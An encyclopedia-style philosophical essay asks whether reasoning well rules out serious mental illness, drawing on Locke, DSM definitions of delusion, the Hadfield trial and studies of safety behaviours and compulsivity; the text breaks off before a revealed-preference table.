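# Rationality and Serious Mental Illness: Whether Reasoning Well Guarantees Sanity

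## Kinds of rationality, mental illness and sanity

The English philosopher John Locke held in *Of Discerning, and other operations of the Mind*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), that mad people can still reason. They join some ideas together wrongly, take the result for truth, and then "argue right from wrong principles". A man who believes he is a king correctly infers that others owe him attendance and obedience. People who think they are made of glass take the care that a brittle body would need. Locke added that a man could be sensible about everything else yet as frantic on one subject as any inmate of Bedlam, the London asylum.

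Reasoning well may not guarantee sanity. Philosophers, psychiatrists, economists and lawyers have all had reason to ask how far this holds for serious mental illness, meaning a mental disorder that severely impairs a person's life. The usual examples are schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and severe depression. The answer depends largely on what "reasoning well" means. Being good at getting what one wants is different from weighing evidence fairly. A person may have either ability without the other, or have both and still want something terrible.

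*John Locke's Account of Madness* (Tabb, 2023) explains that Locke decided in his notebooks of the 1670s that madness begins when a person takes a combination of ideas to be true of the world, not in sensation or in drawing conclusions. This was unusual at a time when physicians looked for madness in the brain, the nerves or the humours. In the fourth edition of the *Essay* (1700), he added a mechanism, the association of ideas: chance, habit or a strong passion can bind two ideas so tightly that they feel like one. For example, a man who once made himself sick on honey cannot afterwards think of it without disgust. Argument does little against such a bond, and the only cure Locke mentioned there was time. He also thought that most people have bonds of this kind, so on his account madness differs from ordinary error only in degree.

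### What "rational" can mean

Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends, given one's beliefs, whatever the ends are. Way gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking in *Instrumental Rationality*. It would be rational for her to stop buying cigarettes, and irrational to take no steps to quit.

The principle behind the example is hard to state. On a simple version, anyone who intends an end and believes some means necessary to it ought to take that means. This implies that a student who intends to pass a class and believes he can do so only by cheating ought to cheat, which many philosophers find absurd. One common repair, which Way sets out, instead forbids the combination of intending an end, believing a means necessary to it, and not taking that means. The student can then comply by cheating, by giving up on passing, or by no longer believing that he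 has to cheat. This version has critics too, partly because it treats these options as equally good. Someone bent on destroying himself would satisfy it as well by carrying out his plan as by abandoning it.

Coherence is consistency among a person's own beliefs, preferences and intentions. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, describe a woman who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. Any two of these beliefs are consistent, but all three together are not. Preferences can also clash, as when a diner prefers soup to salad, salad to fish and fish to soup. An observer can spot such failures without knowing the person's circumstances or whether any of the beliefs is true. Kiesewetter and Worsnip count many instrumental failures as incoherence too, as when someone intends to shop for groceries today and believes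 that she must get on her bike now to do it, but does not intend to get on the bike. Coherence therefore overlaps with instrumental rationality, but it also applies to beliefs and preferences that serve no plan.

Epistemic rationality means forming and revising beliefs as the evidence warrants. A baseball fan who is sure, without enough evidence, that his team will win today falls short of epistemic rationality. But if he has overrated his evidence without noticing, he can still be coherent, because his attitudes do not conflict with one another.

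Substantive rationality is having ends that there is good reason to have, if ends can be judged in this way. Most people would call it irrational to bet one's life savings on a horse race. But a man who wants that thrill above everything, and accepts that he will probably be ruined, may have perfectly consistent attitudes and understand the odds. If he is irrational, it must be because of what he wants. Kiesewetter and Worsnip use "substantive rationality" more broadly, for responding properly to reasons of any kind, including evidence. The narrower use keeps questions about goals separate from questions about belief. Some philosophers, including John Broome, reserve the word "rationality" for coherence. They can still say that the gambler has every reason not to bet, but they would not call him irrational for betting.

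### Meeting one norm while breaking another

Philosophers have constructed cases in which a person meets one of these norms but violates another. In one, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a woman wants a gin and tonic, believes that the bottle in front of her holds gin, and mixes a drink from it, but the bottle holds petrol. Given her belief, she has chosen a suitable means to her end, and her attitudes are coherent. If the bottle had a gin label, her belief may also have been reasonable, and she was only unlucky. If she ignored the smell, she failed epistemically, but her choice of means was still suitable given her belief.

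The same entry also describes a man whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. His belief is true, he has chosen the right means, and he is fully coherent. The entry calls him a madman, but only his aim could justify that label.

An example that Kiesewetter and Worsnip adapt from the philosopher Daniel Fogal shows that beliefs can be coherent without being epistemically rational. Ali believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. If he also believes that he cannot fly, he is inconsistent as well as wrong. He could restore consistency by concluding that he can fly, but that would be worse for him. His first two beliefs also give him no good reason to draw that conclusion, since nothing supports the belief that he is Superman. Locke's king resembles an Ali who has reached consistency in this way.

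Actual patients are often less consistent than the ones in Locke's chapter. Many do act on their delusions. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (Bortolotti and Miyazono, 2015) mentions people who broke off contact with their families, moved to another city or abandoned their studies. But it also discusses a woman who claimed to be the queen but did not behave like royalty, and a man who said that the hospital nurses wanted to poison him but ate the food they gave him. A young woman with the Cotard delusion, the conviction that one is dead or disembodied, agreed that dead people do not usually move or talk and that she did both, but still believed she was dead.

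These cases count against Locke's view as a general description, since the patients do not draw the conclusions that follow from their delusions, but how strongly they count against it is less clear. Some philosophers doubt that a patient who eats the food really believes it is poisoned. If he does not, his conduct contradicts no belief. Bortolotti and Miyazono point out that schizophrenia damages motivation, so a person may sincerely hold a belief and intend to act on it but never do so. They also note that many people without mental illness say one thing and do another. Whether bad reasoning produces the delusion is a separate dispute.

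### Mental disorder, psychosis and delusion

Psychiatrists in many countries use the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM, whose current edition is the DSM-5-TR of 2022. *Definitions of “Mental Disorder” from DSM-III to DSM-5* (Vacca, Mura and colleagues, 2025) compares the definitions the Association has adopted since 1980. Under the current definition, a mental disorder is a clinically significant disturbance in a person's thinking, emotional control or behaviour that reflects a dysfunction in the processes underlying mental life. Such disorders usually involve marked distress or disability. An expected or culturally approved reaction to a common loss, such as a death in the family, is not a disorder. Nor is deviant behaviour or conflict with society, unless it results from a dysfunction in the person.

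Rationality does not appear in this definition. The disturbance may lie in emotion or behaviour alone, so a person can qualify while thinking clearly. From 1987 until 2013 the definition described a disorder as associated with distress, disability or a raised risk of harm. The 2013 revision added the word "usually", and several philosophers read the change as making harm unnecessary. On that reading, a person who functions well and gets what she wants could still have a disorder.

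The psychiatrist Alfonso Troisi also criticized the definition as tautological, because it explains disorder by dysfunction without saying what a dysfunction is. Jerome Wakefield had already addressed this gap in 1992 by defining a disorder as the failure of an internal mechanism to do what it evolved to do, where the failure harms the person by the standards of their culture. On his account, a lapse in reasoning is not enough for a disorder, since people often reason badly when no mechanism has failed.

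Norms of rationality do enter the criteria for particular conditions. The DSM criteria for major depression include excessive or inappropriate guilt, so a clinician applying them needs some view of how much guilt is appropriate. Much like Locke's account of madness, the tenth edition of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases described schizophrenia as a distortion of thinking and perception in which intellectual capacity usually survives, although some deficits may develop over time.

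Psychosis is a state of impaired contact with reality, with delusions, hallucinations or disordered thought. Several illnesses can produce it, including schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and severe depression, but a person can be severely depressed without ever being psychotic.

DSM-5 defines delusion in two ways, and the difference bears directly on Locke. Its text on schizophrenia describes delusions as fixed beliefs that a person does not give up when the evidence goes against them. Its glossary is stricter. There, a delusion must be false and must rest on a mistaken inference about external reality. The person must also cling to it although almost everybody else disagrees and there is obvious proof against it, and it must not be a belief that people of the same culture usually share. Clinicians call a delusion bizarre when it is plainly implausible, people of the same culture cannot make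 sense of it, and it does not derive from ordinary experience. According to *I was trying to save the world*, a study of delusion-like ideas among Western meditators, the most common kinds across cultures are delusions of persecution, of reference (taking ordinary events or gestures as messages to oneself) and of grandeur.

The glossary wording has drawn most of the objections. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) recounts, the neuropsychologist Max Coltheart asked whether a true belief could still be a delusion if the believer had no good reason for it. For example, a man may be certain that his wife is unfaithful because of a pattern in the wallpaper, and she may happen to be unfaithful. Coltheart also asked whether every delusion must rest on an inference, and whether "I have no bodily organs" is a belief about external reality at all. Requiring an incorrect inference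 also makes it true by definition that every deluded person reasoned badly in forming the delusion, when researchers have been trying to find out whether that is so. The fixed-belief wording leaves that question open, and it is the better starting point for defining a delusion as a belief held fixedly against strong contrary evidence and not shared by the person's culture.

Neither wording cleanly separates delusion from everyday error. *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* points out that believing something against the evidence is not unusual in itself. Racist and superstitious beliefs can be as badly supported and as hard to shift as a delusion of persecution, yet nobody takes them as proof of illness. So a lapse of epistemic rationality, even a persistent one, is not sufficient for mental disorder.

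### Insanity, and madness with the intellect unharmed

"Insanity" is now a legal term, not a psychiatric diagnosis. A clinician may find that a defendant has schizophrenia, and a court then decides, under a legal test, whether he was insane when he acted. Many people with schizophrenia would not meet that test. "Sanity" has kept a looser meaning, soundness of mind. In a clinic it tends to mean freedom from psychosis, and in law the condition for holding someone responsible. Philosophers have given it richer senses. Susan Wolf's, for example, includes an ability to see values as well as facts correctly.

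In the nineteenth century insanity was still a medical word, and some physicians thought Locke had defined it too narrowly. The French physician Philippe Pinel described *manie sans délire*, mania without delirium, in which a patient's intellect was sound but a kind of instinctive fury carried him away. In 1835 the English physician James Cowles Prichard introduced "moral insanity" for a morbid perversion of feelings, habits and impulses with no notable defect of reasoning and no delusions or hallucinations. "Moral" here meant roughly "emotional". The diagnosis was widely accepted in Europe and America for the rest of the century, but it was a catch-all whose cases had little in common beyond the absence of delusion, so it is weak evidence about any particular illness. Locke's madmen had false premises, however, and the diagnosis did record a possibility he had left out, that patients could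 hold true beliefs and reason validly while their illness ruined their lives.

### Three questions that run together

The claim that mentally ill people can be rational may mean several things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

They may mean that an ill person can act rationally at times, which is hardly in doubt. According to *‘An experience of meaning’*, a 20-year study of people with psychotic illness, many delusions come and go within episodes as well as between them, and the illnesses themselves usually remit and relapse. *Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia* explains that current manuals define delusional disorder by a single "positive" symptom (something illness adds to experience rather than takes away), the delusion. It is the nearest modern diagnosis to Locke's man who is mad in one particular. A person with this disorder may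 plan a journey or check a bill as well as anyone. But sensible conduct during a remission, or on a subject the delusion does not touch, is weak evidence of what the illness does to reasoning where it is active.

A stronger claim is that an illness can leave some kind of rationality wholly intact. To establish this for coherence, for example, one would have to show that patients are as consistent as other people while they are ill, and on the subjects that the illness affects. Locke offered only anecdotes, which cannot show this. It takes a comparison with healthy people on the same tasks. The standard has to be how those people actually perform, rather than flawless reasoning, because psychologists have found since the 1970s that people in general fail simple tests of logic and probability and hold inconsistent preferences.

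The remaining question is whether perfect rationality of a given kind would rule out mental illness. Nobody has met a perfectly rational person, so the arguments depend on definitions and imagined cases. If the DSM glossary is right that delusions involve incorrect inference, someone who reasoned flawlessly about evidence could not have one, though she might still meet the definition of mental disorder through her emotions or behaviour. Answering this question does not settle whether illness leaves patients' rationality intact. A patient might handle evidence as well as people ordinarily do, even though a perfect reasoner with the same experiences might have rejected the delusion. Perfect coherence might also be compatible with illness in principle while every illness people actually have damages coherence. Ali's case shows that the two are compatible in principle, because he can remove the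 contradictions from his beliefs by deciding that he can fly and that everyone who denies it is lying, and he will still be deluded.

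## Pursuing goals effectively while ill

Suppose Ali now acts on his beliefs. He wants to cross a gorge and, sure that he can fly, steps off the edge. An onlooker would call him mad, but if he could fly, this would be a good way to cross. Whether his action is practically irrational depends on what practical rationality requires.

### The means-end norm

John Broome states the requirement in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013). In simplified form, if a person intends an end, believes she will not achieve it unless she takes a certain means, and believes she will not take that means unless she intends to, then rationality requires her to intend to take it or to change one of these attitudes. The last condition excludes things that happen anyway. Someone who intends to live until Friday knows she must keep breathing, but she need not intend to breathe.

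E stands for intending the end, B for the two beliefs, M for intending the means, and R[...] for "rationality requires that". Broome's norm is R[if E and B, then M]. The simple version that would oblige a student to cheat is "if E and B, then R[M]". It requires anyone with E and B to intend the means, whereas a person can comply with Broome's norm either by intending the means or by no longer intending the end. A person could also comply by dropping one of the beliefs, but epistemic rationality would count against that, because the inconvenience of a belief is no evidence against it.

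The norm covers only means that a person thinks are necessary. When several means could achieve her goal, she also needs to choose one that she expects to work and that won't set back her other goals more than she is willing to accept. Economists state this precisely using probabilities and consistent preferences.

Neither requirement excludes delusion, and the argument for this takes four steps.

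1. Whether a person meets the norm depends on her ends, her beliefs about means, and what she intends or does about them.
2. The norm sets no standard for how she came by those beliefs, whether they are true, or whether the ends are worth having.
3. A delusion is a belief that a person holds fixedly against strong contrary evidence.
4. So if one person meets the norm while holding a well-founded belief, another person with the same end, the same belief held as a delusion, and the same conduct meets it too.

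Two women might each change trains because they believe that a man is following them. The police have warned one of them about a stalker. The other has a delusion of persecution, and the man she fears is a stranger on his way to work. Changing trains serves each woman's goal of getting away from the man equally well. Gillett (1992) describes the general problem as a persistent one for psychiatry and philosophy, because on most accounts of rationality a severely deluded patient may qualify as quite rational.

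A critic can attack the third step by denying that delusions are beliefs. Or she can accept that the argument shows what is possible, but doubt that illness ever leaves the rest of a person's planning intact. Answering the second objection requires actual cases.

### James Hadfield's plan

On 15 May 1800 James Hadfield, a former soldier, fired a horse pistol at George III as the king entered the royal box at Drury Lane Theatre in London. Moran (1985), in *The Origin of Insanity as a Special Verdict*, reconstructed the case from government legal papers, newspapers and the trial transcript. Hadfield had suffered sabre wounds to the head while fighting in Flanders, and the army had discharged him as insane. He believed that he was in constant communication with God and that the world would soon end, as Bannister Truelock, a cobbler who claimed to be the Supreme Being, had told him. He also believed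 that he had to sacrifice his life, as Christ had, for the salvation of others, but that he ought not to kill himself.

Hadfield therefore wanted to die at someone else's hands and had a reason not to kill himself. He bought a pistol, got into the pit of the theatre without attracting notice, and fired from the best position he could find. Many retellings say he sought execution by the state. According to the reports of his first examination, he had hoped that the crowd would attack and kill him, although the Duke of York, who was present, testified that Hadfield knew his life was now forfeit. An attack on the king could lead to either death, even if he hit no one. Bethlem Museum of the Mind's *The Trial* quotes him as saying, "I knew the attempt alone would answer my purpose." Whether he shot to miss is uncertain. He told the magistrate that he was as good a shot as any in England and would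 have killed the king if he had meant to. But a musician in the orchestra saw him take direct and steady aim, and the ball passed less than eighteen inches above the king's head.

By his own account, Hadfield satisfied the means-end norm. He intended to die by another's hand, believed that he would have to provoke someone into killing him, and carried out his plan competently. He also seems to have weighed the consequences, since The Newgate Calendar's *James Hadfield* reports that his only regret was for his wife. The plan failed because the musicians dragged him to safety and a jury later acquitted him, but the failure does not make it instrumentally irrational, any more than the petrol in the gin bottle makes the drinker's choice irrational.

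At the trial both sides agreed about most of these facts but disagreed about what followed from them. The attorney general, Sir John Mitford, argued that a man who could form a plan and carry it through had enough reason to be guilty. He cited Edward Arnold, who was convicted in 1723 of shooting at Lord Onslow. Arnold's mind was clearly disordered, but he had been able to form "a steady and resolute design". Hadfield's counsel, Thomas Erskine, replied that no madman had ever suffered the total loss of memory and understanding that the old authorities required. He said the true character of insanity was delusion without frenzy. A madman might reason with great subtlety, but from false premises that the clearest evidence could not shake. Erskine asked the jury to imagine a man who sets out to smash a potter's vessel, out of malice towards its owner, and kills a person he mistakes for the vessel.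 This man knows good from evil and has done what he set out to do, but Erskine thought that no one could convict him of murder.

Erskine's reply turns Locke's account of madness into a legal defence, and it defeats Mitford's inference. Skilful planning shows that a man can fit means to ends, but so can the killer who believes his victim is a potter's vessel. Hadfield's acquittal is weaker support for Erskine's argument. Moran thinks the visible damage to Hadfield's head probably explains the verdict better than the force of the legal or medical arguments.

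The case also does not show that Hadfield's illness had spared his practical reasoning as a whole. Two nights before the shooting he tried to kill his eight-month-old son, whom he loved, and said that God had told him to do it. According to his sister-in-law, he and Truelock also planned to build a house where they would live together as God and Satan. Unless he had given up that plan by the time of the shooting, it was hard to reconcile with his expectation that the world would end and his intention to die for mankind first. He chose effective means for his plan that evening, but his goals over the preceding weeks may have been inconsistent with one another.

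### Safety behaviours

Hadfield's case was extraordinary, but people often act purposefully on delusions in less dramatic ways. Daniel Freeman, a clinical psychologist at Oxford, and his colleagues use the term "safety behaviours" for actions people take to prevent the harm they fear. Someone with a persecutory delusion, the conviction that others intend to hurt her, may stay indoors, scan the street for pursuers, carry a weapon or be especially friendly to a suspected enemy. All of these actions would be reasonable if the threat were real.

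Schönig, Lincoln and Krkovic (2026), in *Safety behaviors maintain persecutory ideation in individuals with psychotic disorders*, studied 64 people in Germany who had schizophrenia or a related disorder and at least raised levels of persecutory thinking. Using an interview devised by Freeman, Garety and Kuipers, which sorts safety behaviours into seven types, they found that 59 people (92.2%) had used at least one in the previous month. Avoiding situations was the most frequent type, and 84.4% had protected themselves while in a situation they found threatening. In *Understanding and Managing Cognitive Distortions in Individuals With Schizophrenia* (2023), only 47% of the patients who acted on their delusions used safety behaviours, but that study used a different questionnaire, which may have missed some of these behaviours.

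One of the interview's seven categories is for "delusional" actions, those that do not logically reduce the threat. Schönig and colleagues give the example of someone who goes to one place while thinking hard about another, in order to mislead persecutors who may be able to read minds. Anyone who believed in such persecutors would find this a sensible precaution. The category therefore seems to include both acts that would not help even if the delusion were true and acts that make sense only because of a further delusion. Only the first kind would violate the means-end norm. Patients reported delusional actions and aggression less often than any other type, so even by the interview's strict standard, most protective conduct fits the feared threat.

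Safety behaviours may also help to maintain the delusion. If a woman stays at home for a month and nobody attacks her, she can credit the locked door and never find out that the street was safe. To test this, Schönig and colleagues used smartphones to prompt participants ten times a day for a week, asking about suspicion, mood and protective actions since the last prompt. Participants answered about two thirds of the 4,082 prompts. Stronger persecutory thinking at one prompt predicted more safety behaviour at the next, with a standardised coefficient of 0.16. Safety behaviour predicted stronger persecutory thinking (0.13) and worse mood (0.18) at the following prompt. These effects are small. Their timing fits the idea that persecutory thinking and safety behaviour reinforce each other, but a third cause, such as a worsening episode, could be increasing both.

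An experiment by Freeman and colleagues, *Virtual reality in the treatment of persecutory delusions* (2016), gives more direct support. They recruited 30 patients who held a current persecutory delusion with at least 50% conviction and who used safety behaviours around other people. They randomly assigned the patients to use or drop these behaviours in virtual social settings. Conviction and distress fell more in those who dropped them. The sample was small, but random assignment guards against a third factor explaining the difference.

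If this is right, a person can pursue safety in ways that suit her beliefs and end up less able to discover that she is safe. Instrumental rationality gives her no reason to stop, since she believes the precautions are working. *Helping Patients With Persecutory Delusions Find Safety* (Freeman, 2026) describes a treatment built around this difficulty, which sets up experiences from which patients can learn that there is no current threat. A patient who agrees to try must take what she sees as a risk. Instrumental rationality can support that choice if she also wants to go out and see friends and thinks this is worth the danger, but it can equally support staying behind a locked door.

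### Whether a believer must be largely rational

A deeper objection is to the idea that a delusion could replace a well-founded belief while everything else about the person stayed the same. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a creature counts as having beliefs only if it is largely rational. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973) he imagined an interpreter faced with speakers of an unknown language. She can observe which sentences they accept and when, but she does not know what the sentences mean or what the speakers believe. If they accept a certain sentence whenever it rains, she may guess that it means "it is raining", but only by assuming that they are usually right about the weather. Without this assumption, she could make any translation fit by attributing strange beliefs to the speakers. Davidson concluded that unless an interpreter can see people as mostly right and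 mostly consistent, she has no reason to credit them with beliefs at all.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett reached a similar view by considering how we predict behaviour. His *True Believers* (1981) describes the intentional stance, in which we predict what someone will do by treating her as a rational agent. We work out what she ought to believe given her situation and what she ought to want given her needs, then expect her to act to get what she wants. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense. If someone were so irrational that the strategy failed, nothing would make it true that she believed one thing rather than another.

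Both philosophers allow for lapses, so neither Locke's king nor Hadfield is a counterexample. Hadfield knew what a pistol was, where George III would be and how a crowd might treat an assassin. Davidson could say that we are entitled to say Hadfield had a delusion about salvation only because he had these ordinary beliefs and acted in ways that fit them well. On this view, a deluded person can be instrumentally rational, and must be to some degree to have a delusion at all.

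John Campbell raised a difficulty in *Rationality, Meaning, and the Analysis of Delusion* (2001). In the Capgras delusion, a person is convinced that an impostor has replaced someone close to him. A man may say of his wife, "That is not my wife." Understanding such a remark ordinarily means knowing what would count for or against it, such as whether the woman remembers their wedding. The patient does not apply these checks, or gives them no weight when others do, so it is doubtful that he means what other people would mean by those words. If he does not, he is not expressing the belief he seems to express, and the third step of the argument from the norm fails for him. If he does, a person can evidently have a belief without the rational connections that Davidson and Dennett insist on. Campbell suggested that such delusions work like the certainties Ludwig Wittgenstein described, such as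 that the earth has existed for a long time. People do not test these certainties because they rely on them to test everything else.

Campbell later dropped the requirement of rationality altogether, as Thornton (2015) explains in *Against Explanatory Minimalism in Psychiatry*. Campbell's later view starts from David Hume's claim that causes need not be intelligibly linked to their effects. Suppose a patient sees a man stroke his chin and concludes that he thinks she needs a shave. On this view, her belief that he stroked his chin causes her conclusion if changing the belief would be a way of changing the conclusion, whether or not the inference makes sense. To speak of beliefs and desires, we need only find states that control others in large, specific and systematic ways, as a car's pedals and wheel control its movement. Thornton objects that knowing how to control a state does not explain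 what makes it a belief, or a belief about shaving in particular.

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti holds that delusions are beliefs and that beliefs need not be rational. In a chapter on what philosophers can learn from delusions, she concludes that a belief need not be epistemically rational for others to use it in interpreting behaviour. She also denies that badly supported beliefs are rare exceptions in a mostly rational mind. A teacher may go on thinking that girls are bad at mathematics whatever marks they get, and this still counts as a belief because it helps explain how he treats them. Delusions can explain conduct in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who was convinced that he had a second head, belonging to his wife's gynaecologist. He attacked it with an axe and then tried to shoot it off.

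This reply works well against the demand for good evidence but less well against the rest of Davidson's claim, because the man's attack is intelligible as an attempt to get rid of the head. Observers can make sense of him without assuming that he is epistemically rational, but they still rely on his acting to achieve a goal. The harder cases are people who seem to have a belief and a desire but do not act accordingly.

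### Acting against one's beliefs or aims

The hospital patient who says that the nurses are poisoning his food, but eats it anyway, appears to be such a case. He violates the norm only if he intends to avoid poison, believes that he must refuse the food to do so, and does not refuse it. But he may not really believe what he says. He may no longer care whether he lives, in which case he has given up the end and complies with the norm. Or he may think that the nurses will poison him whatever he does, so he may as well not go hungry. A clinician could begin to tell these explanations apart by offering him a sealed packet of biscuits alongside the tray. If he reaches for the packet, the belief is affecting his choices after all. Philosophers often repeat this story, but without such evidence it is unclear which requirement he fails, if any.

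Loss of motivation, which both schizophrenia and severe depression can cause, raises a similar problem. It can take three forms that look alike from outside. Someone who stops wanting to see her friends, and so stops ringing them, violates no means-end norm, although she has lost something important. If she still intends to see them and knows that she has to ring, but never forms the intention to pick up the phone, she is instrumentally irrational in Broome's sense. If she intends to ring every evening but never does, her intentions are in order but she fails to carry them out.

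Loss of motivation can look like rational avoidance. A man who never leaves his flat may be hiding from persecutors or may have no wish to go anywhere. Schönig and colleagues measured loss of motivation separately and, after accounting for it, found that safety behaviour was still associated with persecutory thinking, anxiety and depression. This suggests that much of the avoidance they recorded was protective.

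Compulsions seem to offer the clearest conflict, because the person often sees it herself. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may wash their hands for hours or check a lock thirty times while agreeing that it is pointless. Under the DSM criteria, a compulsion aims to reduce anxiety or prevent some dreaded event, but has no realistic connection with that event or is clearly excessive. So a compulsion can serve one goal, a few minutes' relief, while defeating others. A woman who intends to reach work by nine, and believes that she must leave the sink now to do it, violates the norm if she neither intends to leave nor gives up that goal. A useless act violates the norm only when it displaces a means she thinks necessary.

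Psychologists have tried to explain such behaviour by distinguishing goal-directed control from habit. In goal-directed control, a person chooses an action for the result she expects, while in habit she repeats what has worked before, whether or not it still does. Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, tested the idea online with 548 members of the general public and then with another 1,413. In each round of the task, a participant chose between two pictures. Each picture usually led to its own second screen, but in 30% of rounds it led to the other picture's screen. There the participant chose again, for a chance of a small payment, and the odds changed slowly.

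The informative rounds are those in which someone wins after an unusual switch of screens. Someone acting from habit will repeat the first choice because it was followed by money, while someone pursuing the goal will switch to the other picture because it is more likely to lead back to the winning screen. The participants also filled in questionnaires on a range of psychiatric symptoms, and the answers fell into three clusters: anxiety and depression, social withdrawal, and compulsive behaviour with intrusive thoughts. Weak goal-directed control was associated mainly with the compulsive cluster. This is some evidence that compulsive people are worse at fitting actions to goals in general, not only in their own rituals. But most of the participants were not patients, and the design could not show whether the weakness leads to compulsions or results from them.

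Gillan, Kalanthroff and colleagues (2020) found further support for the link when they gave the task to 285 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, generalised anxiety disorder or both. Performance was related to how compulsive the patients reported being, not to their diagnosis. Patzelt, Kool and colleagues (2019), in *Incentives Boost Model-Based Control Across a Range of Severity on Several Psychiatric Constructs*, found that people with more severe symptoms also became more goal-directed when the stakes were higher, so the shortfall may be due at least partly to reluctance to make the effort.

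Researchers have also questioned the task itself. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2020) showed that participants who received fuller instructions behaved in an almost wholly goal-directed way, and that people who reason well from a mistaken idea of the task can appear to act from habit. Seow, Benoit and colleagues (2021) then recorded brain activity in 192 people during the task and found that the more compulsive ones registered less clearly which screen usually followed which picture. If that explains their choices, they may be acting reasonably on a poor understanding of what those choices lead to. Under the norm, their beliefs would be at fault, but their actions would still fit those beliefs. This would not explain the woman at the sink, who knows what makes her late.

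### Practical failure as the mark of disorder

Since poor reasoning about evidence does not separate the ill from the well, these cases suggest that mental disorder might instead be defined as a condition that stops people achieving their own goals. This definition explains why delusions bring people to doctors, since people with delusions often lose sleep, work and friends. It also avoids judging anyone by somebody else's aims. Some definitions of delusion already include a similar practical test. Ritunnano and Bortolotti (2021), in *Do delusions have and give meaning?*, cite one on which a belief counts as a delusion only if it jeopardises the person's day-to-day functioning.

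People who function well with psychotic experiences are the main difficulty. Bortolotti (2015), in *Epistemic Benefits of Elaborated and Systematized Delusions in Schizophrenia*, discusses Simon, a lawyer whose colleagues threatened him with a malpractice action. He prayed over an open Bible and found that candle wax had run down and marked some of the words. From then on, wax marks that meant nothing to his family or his Baptist friends gave him what he took to be revelations. These convinced him that he had a special place in God's plan, and with this new confidence he fought the case, won it and advanced his career. Bortolotti also describes Mr A, a man of 66 whom doctors saw only because he had broken his leg. For over ten years he had heard spirits discussing his activities. His doctors diagnosed schizophrenia, but he considered himself gifted and wanted no treatment.

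A defender of the practical test can answer that these men are not ill. Ritunnano and Bortolotti quote a description of Simon according to which his experiences suggest schizophrenia only "if assumed to be pathological". Whether he counts as an exception therefore depends on whether one diagnoses by symptoms or by results, which is the point in dispute. But if Simon had lost his case for reasons unconnected with the revelations, the same experiences would not have become an illness, so the defender must say that disorder requires failure because of the condition. The defender must then accept that, if the revelations had led Simon to neglect the case, he would have been ill because of an outcome that nobody could have predicted from the experiences themselves.

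Such cases are also uncommon. Bortolotti stresses that delusions are a constant source of unhappiness for the great majority of people who have them. She also reports a study by Glenn Roberts in which patients with elaborate delusions scored higher on two measures of purpose in life than patients in remission, rehabilitation nurses and trainee Anglican priests. However, someone who believes he is saving the world may feel a great deal of purpose while making no progress toward that goal.

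A more serious weakness is that illness can change the goals used to measure failure. Hadfield's delusions made him want to die for mankind. Because he survived, he failed to achieve that goal, so the test counts his illness as more disabling than if he had died. A defender of the test could use the goals he had before his injury, but people also change their goals for healthy reasons, so the defender would need another standard to decide which changes count as damage. The test also counts too many people as ill, since poverty, prison and ordinary weakness of will all keep people from their goals. To exclude these cases, a definition has to refer to something wrong in the person's mind, as the DSM does when it requires a dysfunction.

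### Madness as strategy

The philosopher Justin Garson questions whether madness always involves a dysfunction. His *Madness: A Philosophical Exploration* (2022) describes two views. Madness-as-dysfunction, which dominates psychiatry today, holds that a person is mad because a part of their mind or brain has stopped working as it should. Madness-as-strategy holds that at least some madness is a designed feature, and that everything inside the person is working as it should. Garson argues that this second view has a long history, and he finds it in Sigmund Freud, who thought of delusions as attempts at recovery, and in recent evolutionary medicine. Fever is a useful comparison, because doctors once took it to be part of the disease and now understand it as largely a defence against infection.

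Some delusions may help people cope. Ritunnano and Bortolotti describe Barbara, who was hearing voices she could not explain when her unfaithful husband left her for good. She came to believe that God was speaking to her and that she was never wrong. The delusion made sense of the voices, and it may have protected her from guilt and from the suicide she was considering. According to one theory of delusions in schizophrenia, faulty brain signals first make trivial events seem important, which overwhelms the person. The delusion then supplies an explanation, so attention can settle and ordinary learning can resume. This account combines Garson's two views, since it treats the faulty signals as a breakdown and the delusion as a way of coping with it.

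The means-end norm applies only to what a person herself intends. Barbara did not decide to believe in God's messages in order to feel better, and the belief would hardly have comforted her if she had known that this was its purpose. If evolution or some unconscious process produced the belief for her benefit, she has not taken a means to an end, well or badly. A paranoid woman who checks her windows does have a strategy of her own, so the norm applies to her even if her paranoia results only from damage. Evidence that an illness serves a purpose is therefore not evidence that the patient is instrumentally rational. The illness may not even benefit her, because a defence that helps most people, or helps for a while, can still lead a particular patient to lose her job and her family.

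## Mental illness as unusual but consistent preference

The means-end norm deals with one goal at a time, but a person's goals usually compete for the same money and time, so economists ask whether her choices are consistent with one another. On their usual account, a rational person can rank any two options or count them as equally good (completeness). If she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C (transitivity). For gambles, many economists add independence, which requires that her ranking of two gambles not change if she mixes each with the same chance of a third.

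The usual argument for transitivity is that breaking it can cost a person money. A diner who prefers soup to salad, salad to fish and fish to soup could start with fish, pay a little to swap it for salad, a little more to swap that for soup, and a little more to get the fish back. But the axioms put no limit on what a person may want. A woman who ranks heroin above her job, and her job above her friends, satisfies transitivity as long as she also ranks heroin above her friends.

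If rationality requires only consistent preferences, a person could rationally wreck her life without any of the false beliefs that Locke's madmen had. The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz and the economist Bryan Caplan went further, arguing that most of what psychiatrists call mental illness consists of unusual wants. Their argument depends partly on whether ill people's choices are consistent, which economists can test.

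### Inferring preferences from purchases

Economists cannot observe preferences directly, so they infer them from what people buy. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she shows that she likes the first at least as much. If the other bundle was cheaper, she shows that she likes the first more, since she could have bought the other and something extra.

In the table, Ruth and Tom each shop twice. Each pair of numbers lists food first and drink second, so at prices (1, 2) the bundle (1, 2) costs 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

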